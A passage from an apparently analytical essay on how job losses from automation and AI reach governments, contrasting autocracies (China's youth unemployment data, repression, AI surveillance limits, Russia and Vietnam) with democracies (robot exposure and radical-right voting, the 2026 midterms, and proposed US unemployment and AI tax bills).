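China's youth unemployment rate was one of these statistics. In June 2023 it rose for the sixth month in a row, to a record 21.3%. In July Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, estimated in an online article that the true rate in March might have been as high as 46.5% if 16 million young people who were neither studying nor looking for work were counted as unemployed. The article soon disappeared from the website. In August the National Bureau of Statistics suspended publication of the official youth figures.

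China resumed publishing youth unemployment figures in January 2024, reporting a rate of 14.9% for December that excluded students. Newsday (2024) quotes the statistics bureau's explanation that this better reflected the situation of "young people entering society", and that students should concentrate on studying. About 62 million people aged 16 to 24, more than 60% of the age group, were at school or university. Looking at non-students separately is reasonable, since a student who can't find a weekend job is in less trouble than a graduate who can't find any job. But the international standard counts students who are looking for work as unemployed, and the change came just after the rate had reached a record high. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) reports that economists could not judge the December figure without older data calculated in the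 same way. The apparent fall of 6.4 points from the record is therefore weak evidence that more young people were finding work.

The relief was temporary, as the record highs of August 2025 and August 2026 showed.

There is some evidence on why this sort of control has limits. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders*, used Gallup surveys from more than 140 countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that hidden censorship went with higher approval of autocrats, but approval was lower when citizens recognized the censorship. China's suspension of its monthly youth unemployment figures was hard to miss. Wu Keming, an education professor at Hunan Normal University, told Times Higher Education, in *China pauses youth unemployment updates amid graduate jobs crisis*, that it might make the public more anxious and reduce confidence in the figures. Guriev and Treisman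 also found that people's views of the economy roughly track objective indicators in autocracies, as they do in democracies, so people may notice a weak job market even when the government withholds the statistic.

A government may do better by shifting the blame, but *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* argues that elections direct attention back to the regime. The dissertation studied 128 countries that held at least minimally contested elections between 1952 and 2013, and found that elections held during a crisis increased the risk of coup attempts for two or three years. China's leaders avoid that danger because they hold no competitive national elections.

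### Nationalism, ideology and tradition

Nationalism can raise a leader's popularity quickly. According to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, approval of President Vladimir Putin rose from 65% in January 2014 to 80% in March, when Russia annexed Crimea, and reached 89% the next year even though the economy was shrinking. But this support did not keep Russians from objecting when the government announced in 2018 that it would raise the retirement age. Putin's approval fell from 82% in April to 67% in July. In a study of Russian presidents since 1991, done before the annexation of Crimea, Treisman found that wars and media manipulation affected their ratings, but that public perceptions of the economy explained most of the contrast between Boris Yeltsin's decline and Putin's popularity.

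External conflict is also risky. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, during an economic crisis and three days after a large union protest in Buenos Aires. Crowds cheered the invasion, but Britain won the war in June, and the regime was gone by the end of 1983. Nationalist anger can destroy jobs, too. When China moved an oil rig into disputed waters in May 2014, Vietnam's government at first tolerated anti-China protests. Factory workers then attacked industrial parks and damaged hundreds of foreign-owned plants, many of them Taiwanese, before the authorities stopped them.

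A regime can also ask people to endure hardship for a cause. After the Soviet Union collapsed and its aid ended, Cuba's leaders presented shortages as necessary to preserve independence and socialism, and they kept food rationing and free healthcare going. Even so, people rioted on Havana's seafront in August 1994, and Fidel Castro let more than 30,000 Cubans leave on rafts and small boats. It is difficult to say how much of the regime's survival was due to belief, to the police, or to the departure of the people who believed least.

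Tradition may offer better protection, because a monarch can stand apart from the government that failed. In Morocco, where youth unemployment was above 35%, large protests in September and October 2025 demanded better schools and hospitals. The young organizers asked King Mohammed VI to dismiss the government and did not call for an end to the monarchy. The king's standing shifted blame to the government, but the state still had to promise more spending on health and education.

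Few autocrats can copy this. Guriev and Treisman point out that modern autocrats generally lack the traditional or religious authority that supported historical monarchs. China's Communist Party has an ideology, but it's awkward for this purpose because a party that claims to represent the working class would have to explain why the owners of machines are getting rich while workers lose their jobs.

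### Paying supporters and punishing opponents

A ruler who can't satisfy everyone can still satisfy the people most able to end the regime. In 1997 veterans of Zimbabwe's war of independence turned against Mugabe, who bought them off with 50,000 Zimbabwe dollars each and a monthly pension. The government had not budgeted for the payments, and on November 14 the currency lost about 70% of its value against the US dollar. The veterans became some of Mugabe's most violent supporters, but the wider population paid for their loyalty through rising prices. Mugabe also depended on the army, which removed him in 2017.

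Autocrats can use repression to reassure their own elites. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) describes how Mexican presidents threatened the influence of the ruling party's elite by opening the economy to competition. To reassure that elite, they cracked down on opponents they had long tolerated. AI could create a similar conflict between leaders and elites. Kaire suggests that China's AI companies might give Xi Jinping a new group of allies who owe their success to him, and more freedom in dealing with established elites, but doesn't think we know yet how far this goes.

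Burke's data suggest that rulers use more repression when the economy weakens. An extra percentage point of economic growth reduced the likelihood of a purge, meaning the systematic jailing or execution of opponents, by about 35% in the same year. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its data come mainly from New York Times reports, which may have missed purges in countries the paper covered less.

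Iran's rulers relied on force when protests spread to all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Extreme violence can evidently work, at least for a time, but it makes the ruler dependent on the people who carry it out, who may refuse to shoot or may take over. Repression around crisis elections helps explain why more coup attempts follow these elections in autocracies.

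### What AI adds to repression

AI can reduce the number of people a regime needs to watch its population. It can recognize faces in a crowd, filter posts, and sort through leads for human investigators. The best evidence that this helps is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and those purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more products, including commercial ones.

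Predicting who will become a threat is much harder than identifying someone the police already suspect. A prediction system gives each person a score, and officials must choose a threshold above which they treat someone as dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". With a low threshold, the state harasses many harmless people, who may turn against it, but raising the threshold means missing more real opponents.

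The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and classifies 99% of people correctly. It would find nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 other people, so only one flagged person in 1,000 would be a threat. If officials raised the threshold, false alarms might fall to 1,000, but the system might find only six of the ten. The police would still be investigating more than 160 innocent people for each real opponent they found, and four opponents would be free to organize.

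Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot solve this. People learn to avoid whatever behavior the system looks for, such as by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Officials also corrupt the data. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview by Gultasli, Anastasopoulos explains that local officials in China play down signs of trouble because they want to report stability to Beijing. New AI systems then learn from those reports. When people believe the state can see everything, they pretend to be loyal, which makes the dictator's dilemma worse.

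Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic controls. A health code on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022 officials in Henan province turned codes red to stop bank customers from traveling to protest over frozen deposits. An official investigation counted 1,317 people affected. That November, demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest the lockdowns, and on December 7 Beijing abruptly lifted many restrictions while the police pursued some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash".

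The argument is persuasive about mass prediction, but the health codes are a weak test of it, because officials in Henan deliberately misused the codes against customers and no algorithm had mistaken those customers for a danger. The argument also goes too far in claiming that no improvement could change the arithmetic. If a second, independent check wrongly flagged 1% of the people it examined, it would reduce 10,000 false alarms to 100. Human investigators are too expensive to examine 10,000 people closely, but AI may not be. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the two checks would use much of the same data and share some errors. A state can also respond to a weak signal with a warning phone call instead of an arrest, so that each mistake does less harm.

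When an employer dismisses thousands of people in one district, the state can use social insurance records to see where the grievances are, and send money or police there. It is easier to predict which places will see unrest than which people will conspire, because protests over layoffs are far more common than conspiracies. But this information doesn't create jobs, and surveillance designed to pick out individuals is of limited use when a whole city shares the grievance.

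### Why Russia and Vietnam face different problems

Russia was short of workers in the mid-2020s. Official unemployment was below 3% in 2024 and 2025, because the army had recruited hundreds of thousands of men, many people had emigrated, and the generation born in the 1990s was small. The government had to compete with employers for recruits. In July 2024 Putin roughly doubled the federal payment for signing a military contract to 400,000 rubles (about $4,600), and regions added their own bonuses.

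A ruler in this position would mostly welcome software that replaces workers. Labor shortages push up wages and then prices, and very high inflation is one of the more dangerous crises for a regime, though Russia's rate of around 10% in 2024 was far below that level. AI would not fill every gap, because an accountant whose job disappears can't quickly become a welder and may not want to become a soldier. The shortage could also end suddenly. If the war stopped, soldiers would come home from unusually well-paid service to a labor market in which AI had replaced some office workers and drivers. Russia's oil and gas income would give the government more room to respond than most autocracies have, unless it was still paying for the army.

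Vietnam's bargain looks more like China's. Le Hong Hiep argues in *Performance-based Legitimacy* (2012) that economic results have been the Communist Party's most important source of legitimacy since it began market reforms in 1986. But Vietnam's rulers have less scope than China's to steer employers, because foreign-owned companies produce more than 70% of the country's exports. A party official can ask a state enterprise to keep its workers, but a Korean electronics company that is pressed too hard might build its next factory elsewhere.

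Autocracies have often tolerated strikes, at least when workers make demands of a foreign employer. Vietnam had nearly 1,000 strikes in 2011, almost all of them unofficial, and local authorities frequently pressed companies to settle. Tolerating strikes helped the government learn about discontent and directed workers' anger at their employers instead. It would help less with automation, because workers a company no longer needs have little to gain by striking.

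Past warnings about Vietnamese jobs have been wrong or premature. In 2016 the International Labour Organization estimated that 86% of workers in the country's textile, clothing and footwear industries were at high risk from automation. Nearly a decade later, these industries were still major employers and official unemployment was about 2%. The unemployment rate can understate displacement, however, because roughly two-thirds of Vietnamese workers are in informal jobs and few can afford to go without work. Displacement would probably appear first as lower earnings. The party also doesn't protect every job. In early 2025 it approved a restructuring that could eliminate up to one in five public-sector posts, when the economy was growing by more than 7% a year and private employers could be expected to hire some of the people leaving.

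### How much of the support is real?

Claims about the legitimacy of autocracies often rest on surveys, and people who fear the state may lie to interviewers. Researchers try to get around this with list experiments. They give one group a list of, say, three public figures and ask how many they support, but not which ones. Another group gets the same list with the country's leader added. If the average answer is 1.2 in the first group and 1.9 in the second, about 70% of people support the leader, and nobody has had to say whether they do.

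*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Putin at about 80%, less than ten points below the share who expressed support when asked directly. Most of Putin's popularity after the annexation of Crimea therefore seems to have been genuine.

The gap is much larger in China. In *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), Robinson and Tannenberg ran four list experiments in an online survey and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found that 50% to 70% supported the Communist Party, compared with over 90% in typical direct surveys. They consider their estimate an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list method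 either.

List experiments have their own problems. They need large samples because the result is a difference between two noisy averages, and people may count less carefully when a list is longer. When Frye and colleagues repeated their Russian study in 2020 and 2021, they found a bigger gap than in 2015, but also signs that the method was understating support. Supporting a party is also not the same as believing that it has a right to rule, which is what Gilley means by legitimacy.

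Even if surveys overstate support by 25 points, a majority of Chinese people still support the regime, so its legitimacy can't be dismissed as an illusion. Tracking changes in support is harder. If people always overstated their support by the same amount, a fall in the surveys would still indicate a fall in real support. But if the government responded to layoffs with arrests, people would become more afraid, and stated support might hold steady or rise while real support fell.

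Robinson and Tannenberg also found that younger and urban respondents were among those who hid their views most. In China, these are the people who have the most trouble finding a first job. Surveys may therefore be least reliable for the group whose disappointment matters most to the bargain.

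## How does job loss from automation reach governments in democracies?

Elected governments should hear about job loss sooner than autocrats do, but job loss changes policy only after several steps. Workers have to realize that a machine threatens their jobs, want the government to respond, and vote for a party that promises to. That party then has to win and act. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from studies of industrial robots and routine work, and it suggests that workers' original demands often don't reach the government.

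### What threatened workers want

In *Automation and the Welfare State*, Thewissen and Rueda (2019) examined whether people whose work is easy to automate want more help from the state. They reasoned that such workers would see redistribution as insurance against losing their income. They used surveys of 64,639 people in 17 Western countries between 2002 and 2012, and scored each occupation by how routine its tasks were. General managers had the lowest score, at −1.52, and office clerks the highest, at 2.24.

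In the surveys, 65% of people agreed that the government should reduce income differences. Support was higher among people in routine jobs than among others with similar incomes and education. On the five-point response scale, the predicted gap between a general manager and an office clerk was about 0.16 points, close to the gap between union members and non-members. The effect is modest, but it persisted in two dozen alternative versions of the analysis.

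Someone who wants smaller income gaps does not necessarily want special help for workers replaced by machines. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) examined support for such help more directly in Spain. It found little evidence that workers who were at risk from technology, or worried about it, were more supportive of compensation. The worried workers preferred to slow the technology down. Similarly, 58% of Americans in a 2017 Pew survey said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper.

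If the same is true of AI, a democracy that responds to job loss mainly with benefits and retraining may not give threatened workers what they most want.

### Robots and the radical right

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) is the best-known study of automation and voting in Europe, covering 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The researchers first had to work out who was exposed to robots, and a person's current job can be misleading. A factory worker who lost a job to a robot and now drives a van would look safe, because driving is one of the least routine occupations in Thewissen and Rueda's ranking.

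Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labor market before robots were introduced. They combined these estimates with measures of how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots. People more exposed by this measure were more likely to vote for the radical right.

According to three researchers at Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th percentile. This is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5%. Inkstick's *The Italian Job Part II* gives a smaller effect of 2.8 points, based on a comparison with how people would have voted without automation.

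In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) looked for a similar effect in the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated how many robots per thousand workers each of 722 local labor markets had added between 2011 and 2015, based on its mix of industries. They then compared these estimates with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

Without any controls, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with an extra Republican gain of 2.0 points. Comparing only counties in the same state and controlling for demographics, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other factors lowered the estimate to 0.5 points. Robots might still have arrived in places that were changing for unrelated reasons, so another estimate, based on each area's industries in 1980, was used to address this. It came to 1.3 points, and was the figure used to calculate how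 the election would have gone with fewer new robots.

| | Actual result | 10% less robot exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's lead in Michigan (%) | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Trump's lead in Wisconsin (%) | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Trump's lead in Pennsylvania (%) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Electoral votes for Clinton (270 to win) | 232 | 248 | 258 | 278 |

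Hillary Clinton wins the presidency in the last column, but only because she carries Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. With the 0.5-point estimate, she would have gained only Michigan, and Donald Trump would still have won. Fewer than 78,000 votes in these three states decided the election, so many other things could have changed the result too.

County results also can't show that the people who lost work to robots were the ones who switched to Trump. Their neighbors may have switched instead. Automation creates winners and losers in the same area, which is partly why Anelli and colleagues used data on individuals.

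### Why the right gained

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, cites earlier research in which generous welfare spending did not seem to prevent workers affected by technology from drifting toward populists. Jacobs also points out that right-wing populist parties often oppose larger welfare payments. If people in routine jobs want more redistribution, one would expect them to vote for the left instead.

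One explanation is that these voters care about their standing as well as their income. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed individuals over time in three rich democracies and found that support for right-wing populists came mainly from a feeling of falling behind other groups, not from becoming poor. Better unemployment benefits do little for a clerk who still has a job but whose occupation is shrinking and losing respect.

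Piero Stanig, who co-wrote the European robot study, suspects that the decline of labor unions is part of the reason exposure to automation increases support for the radical right. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, he said that the team was collecting data on union membership to test this. The idea is plausible because unions used to give workers an explanation for their losses and a list of demands. Where unions are weak, political parties have more freedom to supply their own explanation.

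### Do voters blame the wrong cause?

Some researchers think that many voters hurt by automation blame immigrants or foreign competition instead, a pattern known as misdirected blame. If they are right, the anger caused by automation could reach governments through elections but lead them to restrict immigration or trade rather than automation.

In a national survey from the 2016 US election, analyzed in *Misattributed Blame?* (Wu, 2022), workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This held even after Wu controlled for the usual explanations of these views. Politicians can encourage people to blame trade and immigration for jobs lost to automation. Frey and colleagues note that Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, but promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had taken over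 long before. In Europe, promises of "taking back control" often come with nostalgia for life before globalization, immigration, computers and robots, according to a passage from the robot study quoted in PRI's *Italian Job Part II* (2022).

But many people do know that technology eliminates jobs. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work. Among those able to work, 35% gave replacement by technology as a reason they had no job, compared with 32% who said that jobs had gone overseas.

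*No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019) tested the theory more directly. In three survey experiments, Zhang gave American workers information about the effects of automation on jobs. This convinced them that automation was a threat but did not change their views on immigration, trade or welfare. If opposition to immigration rested on a simple mistake about who was taking the jobs, correcting the mistake should have reduced it. However, a few paragraphs in a survey may not be enough to undo years of campaign messages.

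Voters who blame trade are sometimes right. Chinese imports did put many Americans out of work, and a town can lose factory jobs to both imports and robots. Anelli and colleagues also found that the link between robots and radical-right voting remained when they controlled for hostility to immigrants. Misdirected blame probably explains some of the populist vote, but nobody has established how much.

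A government can't tell from a vote for a radical-right party whether the voter wanted fewer robots, fewer immigrants or a different prime minister. The problem is similar whether voters are mistaken or care about several things at once. The party's leaders will prefer the interpretation that fits their program. The American tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which brought no measurable gain in jobs, were one result of this kind of politics.

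### Do these findings apply to AI?

The studies of robots and routine work apply only partly to AI. Office and customer service clerks had some of the most routine jobs in Thewissen and Rueda's ranking, and AI now threatens many of those jobs. But engineers and other professionals ranked as fairly safe, and AI can do some of their work too. A researcher who used the old scores today would therefore classify many threatened people as fairly safe.

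People's expectations seem to have changed as well. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* (2020) found that 87.5% of Europeans with little education feared that robots and AI would take people's jobs, over 20 points more than among graduates. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, one of Jacobs's employers. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their own job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure an exact trend, but worry about AI no longer seems to be concentrated among the less educated.

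Across the four countries in Jacobs's survey, people who expected AI to replace them or to damage jobs in their industry were no more likely than others to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Some of those who expected damage to jobs in their industry were less likely to.

One possible reason is that the robot studies measured changes that had already happened, while most of Jacobs's respondents still had jobs and were guessing about the next ten years. Another is that not all of them saw being replaced as a disaster. Among workers who expected AI to take their job, about half of those who valued work mainly for its purpose, company or status thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the money. A third is that populist parties have long had messages about immigration and trade, but have no obvious one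 yet for accountants worried about losing their jobs to AI.

The survey otherwise resembles the older findings. British white-collar workers who felt threatened by AI were more supportive of redistribution, though manual workers were not. This roughly fits Thewissen and Rueda's argument that richer people want insurance more because they have more to lose. If this argument is right, AI could create more demand for protection than robots did, because more of the people at risk are well paid.

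British respondents who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to agree that the political and economic system was rigged for the rich and powerful. Jacobs stresses that these are only correlations. People who distrust politicians may tend to expect the worst from AI.

AI could still make professionals more receptive to populism. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that populists may start to attract highly skilled workers, who were not at the center of earlier revolts. Jacobs's figures do not yet support this prediction, but professionals who lose their jobs may vote differently from those who told pollsters in 2026 that they might lose theirs.

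Professionals who lose their jobs may also get less sympathy from other voters. *Technological Change, University Education, and Welfare State Preferences* (Hope, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 4,000 Americans, in which people were less willing to give welfare support to the university educated. Graduates also considered themselves less in need of it.

It's unclear how far money would satisfy those who did ask for help. When Jacobs offered workers a hypothetical guaranteed income to leave their job, about three-quarters would have accepted their current salary or less, but one in five refused even 120% of it. Workers who valued their job mainly for its status were the most willing to leave, and many of them planned to look for other paid work or start a business. Losing a particular job may therefore matter less to them than losing the chance of a better one. If AI reduced the number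 of good jobs, a guaranteed income could not replace that chance.

### AI jobs in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections on November 3, 2026 were the first major US elections in which AI was a prominent issue. In a May 2025 survey cited in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, over 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that supporters of more AI regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 percentage points.

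Before the election, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quoted an analyst who was watching for a politician to use the issue of AI to take over a party, as Trump had used trade. Democrats had not yet agreed on a strategy, but some were likely to copy Abigail Spanberger, who won Virginia's 2025 governor's race partly by promising to make data centers pay their fair share for electricity.

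Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They talked about job losses, but also about utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

There is little evidence that this was a vote against a government that had let AI take people's jobs. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party also usually does badly in midterms, and has lost seats in the House of Representatives in every one since 1938 except those of 1998 and 2002.

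AI mattered most in local votes on data centers. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Opponents mainly objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Residents can vote to keep a data center out of their town, but they have no similar way to vote against software that an employer in another state uses instead of hiring their children.

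The midterms are also a poor test of how voters would respond to mass job loss from AI, because few voters had lost a job to it or were close to someone who had.

Still, politicians can react to an issue before it decides an election. Transformer reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well, and described strong AI legislation as much more likely than before. A member of Congress who expects to lose votes over AI in 2028 has a reason to act in 2027. However, concern about AI safety or electricity prices could lead to laws that don't help displaced workers.

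Politicians may also respond more to some groups than to others. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 questions. It found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent and of organized interest groups, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics respond that affluent and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. If Gilens and Page are even partly right, a threat to higher-paid workers such as lawyers and programmers may get a faster response than the threat to factory workers did. AI companies, which are also wealthy and organized, could influence that response too.

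### Can voters punish a government and keep the system?

Studies of robots give some reason to think that voters who lose work may turn against the political system as well as the government. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), a paper on European voting, found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with the government, as the theory would predict, but also less satisfied with democracy. It used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to separate the effect of robots from that of national politics.

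Thewissen and Rueda found no link between routine work and trust in the police or the legal system, but these are not the institutions that have been losing people's trust. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys from around the world and found that trust in parliaments in democracies fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 13. People seem to have lost confidence mostly in the politicians they elect. That is less dangerous than losing faith in the whole state, but elections work by replacing politicians, so this distrust might eventually make voting seem pointless.

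Most radical-right voters still make their demands through elections, which is not quite the same as rejecting the system, although Anelli and colleagues note that the parties they vote for often show impatience with the institutions of representative democracy. Support for some of these parties has grown well beyond the 5% average in the robot study. Alternative for Germany, for example, won about 10% of the vote in 2021 and 21% in 2025. Researchers have not shown how much automation contributed to this growth, and immigration and inflation were prominent issues in those years.

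Voters can still remove populist parties that damage democratic institutions while in office. Poland's Law and Justice party weakened the independence of the courts after it came to power in 2015, but voters voted it out in 2023. In the United States, Trump refused to accept his defeat in the 2020 election and his supporters attacked the Capitol, but Congress certified the result and Joe Biden took office. Voters' ability to remove a government depends on having courts and officials who will enforce an election result, and some populist leaders attack those courts and officials.

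Voting out a government helps displaced workers only if its replacement does something different. If AI took many jobs and successive governments of different parties failed to respond, voters could reasonably conclude that it made no difference whom they elected. The 2019 study found some sign of this with robots, as people who were more exposed to them felt less able to influence politics.

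## What have democracies done so far about AI job loss?

By early December 2026, elected governments had responded to AI job loss mainly by studying it and paying for training. Workers who had already lost their jobs depended on long-standing unemployment benefits, which vary enormously between countries. The United States had the most ambitious new proposals, but Congress had apparently passed none of them.

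### What American workers can already claim

An American who loses a job to AI can claim the same help as one whose employer goes bankrupt. Unemployment insurance dates from 1935, and each state sets its own benefits within federal rules. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and a few others stop at 12 when unemployment is low. Graduates who have never had a job and most self-employed people get nothing. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-paid workers, points out that most jobless workers aren't eligible.

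A separate federal program, Extended Benefits, adds 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. The federal government normally pays half the cost. Federal law also requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to say whether AI is the reason.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work, and to use any available discretionary funds to retrain displaced workers.

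### State laws

New York has tried to find out how many layoffs AI causes. Since March 2025, it has asked employers on its layoff notice form whether automation contributed. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked the box. Some may have had nothing to report, but companies have little to gain by disclosing that they replaced people with software.

A few state laws go further and protect particular jobs, which is a form of steering. New York passed a law in 2024 that stops state agencies from using AI to displace their employees. The same year, California required every community college course to have a human instructor, although that law protects students as well as teachers.

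Larger groups have had less success. In 2023 California's legislature voted by wide margins to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, as the Teamsters union wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then vetoed a similar one in 2024. In 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire people.

Unions have won some protection without legislation. About 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took their side that December, and their new contract limits the use of automated equipment. The machinery was mostly cranes, not AI, but the episode suggests that American politicians will support limits on automation for workers who can shut down a port.

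US states may soon have less freedom to regulate AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a law firm's guide for employers, says the 269-page draft would also affect how companies manage layoffs and how closely the federal government monitors AI's effect on jobs.

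### Bills to count the lost jobs

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, found six bills explicitly about AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills' two main priorities were collecting better data and supporting training.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most direct of the six, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. Every quarter, large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or were retraining because of it, and how many positions they had left empty. The department would publish the totals. Counting unfilled positions matters because much of the damage seems to be hiring that never happened. The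 bill wouldn't pay workers anything or restrict what companies do.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but would only encourage them to share data on their adoption of AI, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). It would also let the Labor Department hire AI experts and track how workers move between affected jobs.

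GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and New York's empty boxes suggest this is a serious problem. Even an honest employer may not know whether it left a post vacant because of AI or because of weak sales. Warner has since proposed another bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, which American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* describes as voluntary. Companies would accept a voluntary system more easily, but those with the most to hide would probably not take part.

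At a Senate hearing on the PREPARE Act in July 2026, most expert witnesses played down the risk of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said the figures for young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown might have begun before the main generative AI models came out. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organization in Indianapolis, was more worried that people would lose the early jobs where they learn a career. The testimony gave senators good reason to ask for more data and weakened the case for an expensive new benefit.

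### Bills to replace wages and create jobs

Between August and October 2026, Democrats introduced three bills with much more money behind them.

Senator Ron Wyden's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits by January 2028, set a minimum for the share of wages they replace, and make the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes two further programs: a jobseeker's allowance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, such as gig workers, and "Transition Wages" for people retraining after AI displaces them.

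Published accounts differ on how long benefits under the bill would last. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps, and Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, puts the threshold at 8.5% unemployment. Workers who retrain could get up to 26 more weeks. Blake also cites a report that support could last two years. These figures are consistent if the 52 weeks are added to the standard 26, because the 26 weeks for retraining would then bring the total to 104 weeks, or two years.

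A threshold of 8.5% is very high. Since the mid-1980s, US unemployment has reached it only after the 2008 financial crisis and for a few months in 2020. With a workforce of about 170 million, a rise from 4% to 8.5% would mean more than 7.5 million more unemployed people. The 15 million workers Goldman forecasts will be displaced would push the rate that high if they all lost their jobs at once and kept looking for work, but not if the losses were spread over ten years and most of them found other work. The rate can also fall because people leave the labor force rather than find work, as happened in November 2026.

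Transition Wages would help people displaced when overall unemployment is low, but someone would have to decide whether technology had caused each job loss. Officials running Trade Adjustment Assistance had to make the same kind of decision about imports, and the program reached few of the people it was meant for.

Much of Wyden's bill predates the concern about AI. It builds on a reform that he and Senator Michael Bennet proposed after the pandemic exposed gaps in unemployment insurance. According to Bennet's office, the earlier bill would have required every state to offer 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75% of workers' wages. Congress never passed it. AI has given supporters a new argument for changes they already wanted, and those changes could still help workers displaced by AI.

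Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies on either the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from his office. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies often charge by the token. Using both measures would make it harder for a company to avoid the tax by bundling AI with something else at a low price. Anyone can run an open-weight model without buying tokens, so a company using one would pay the tax itself, but only if it used the model to cut workforce costs.

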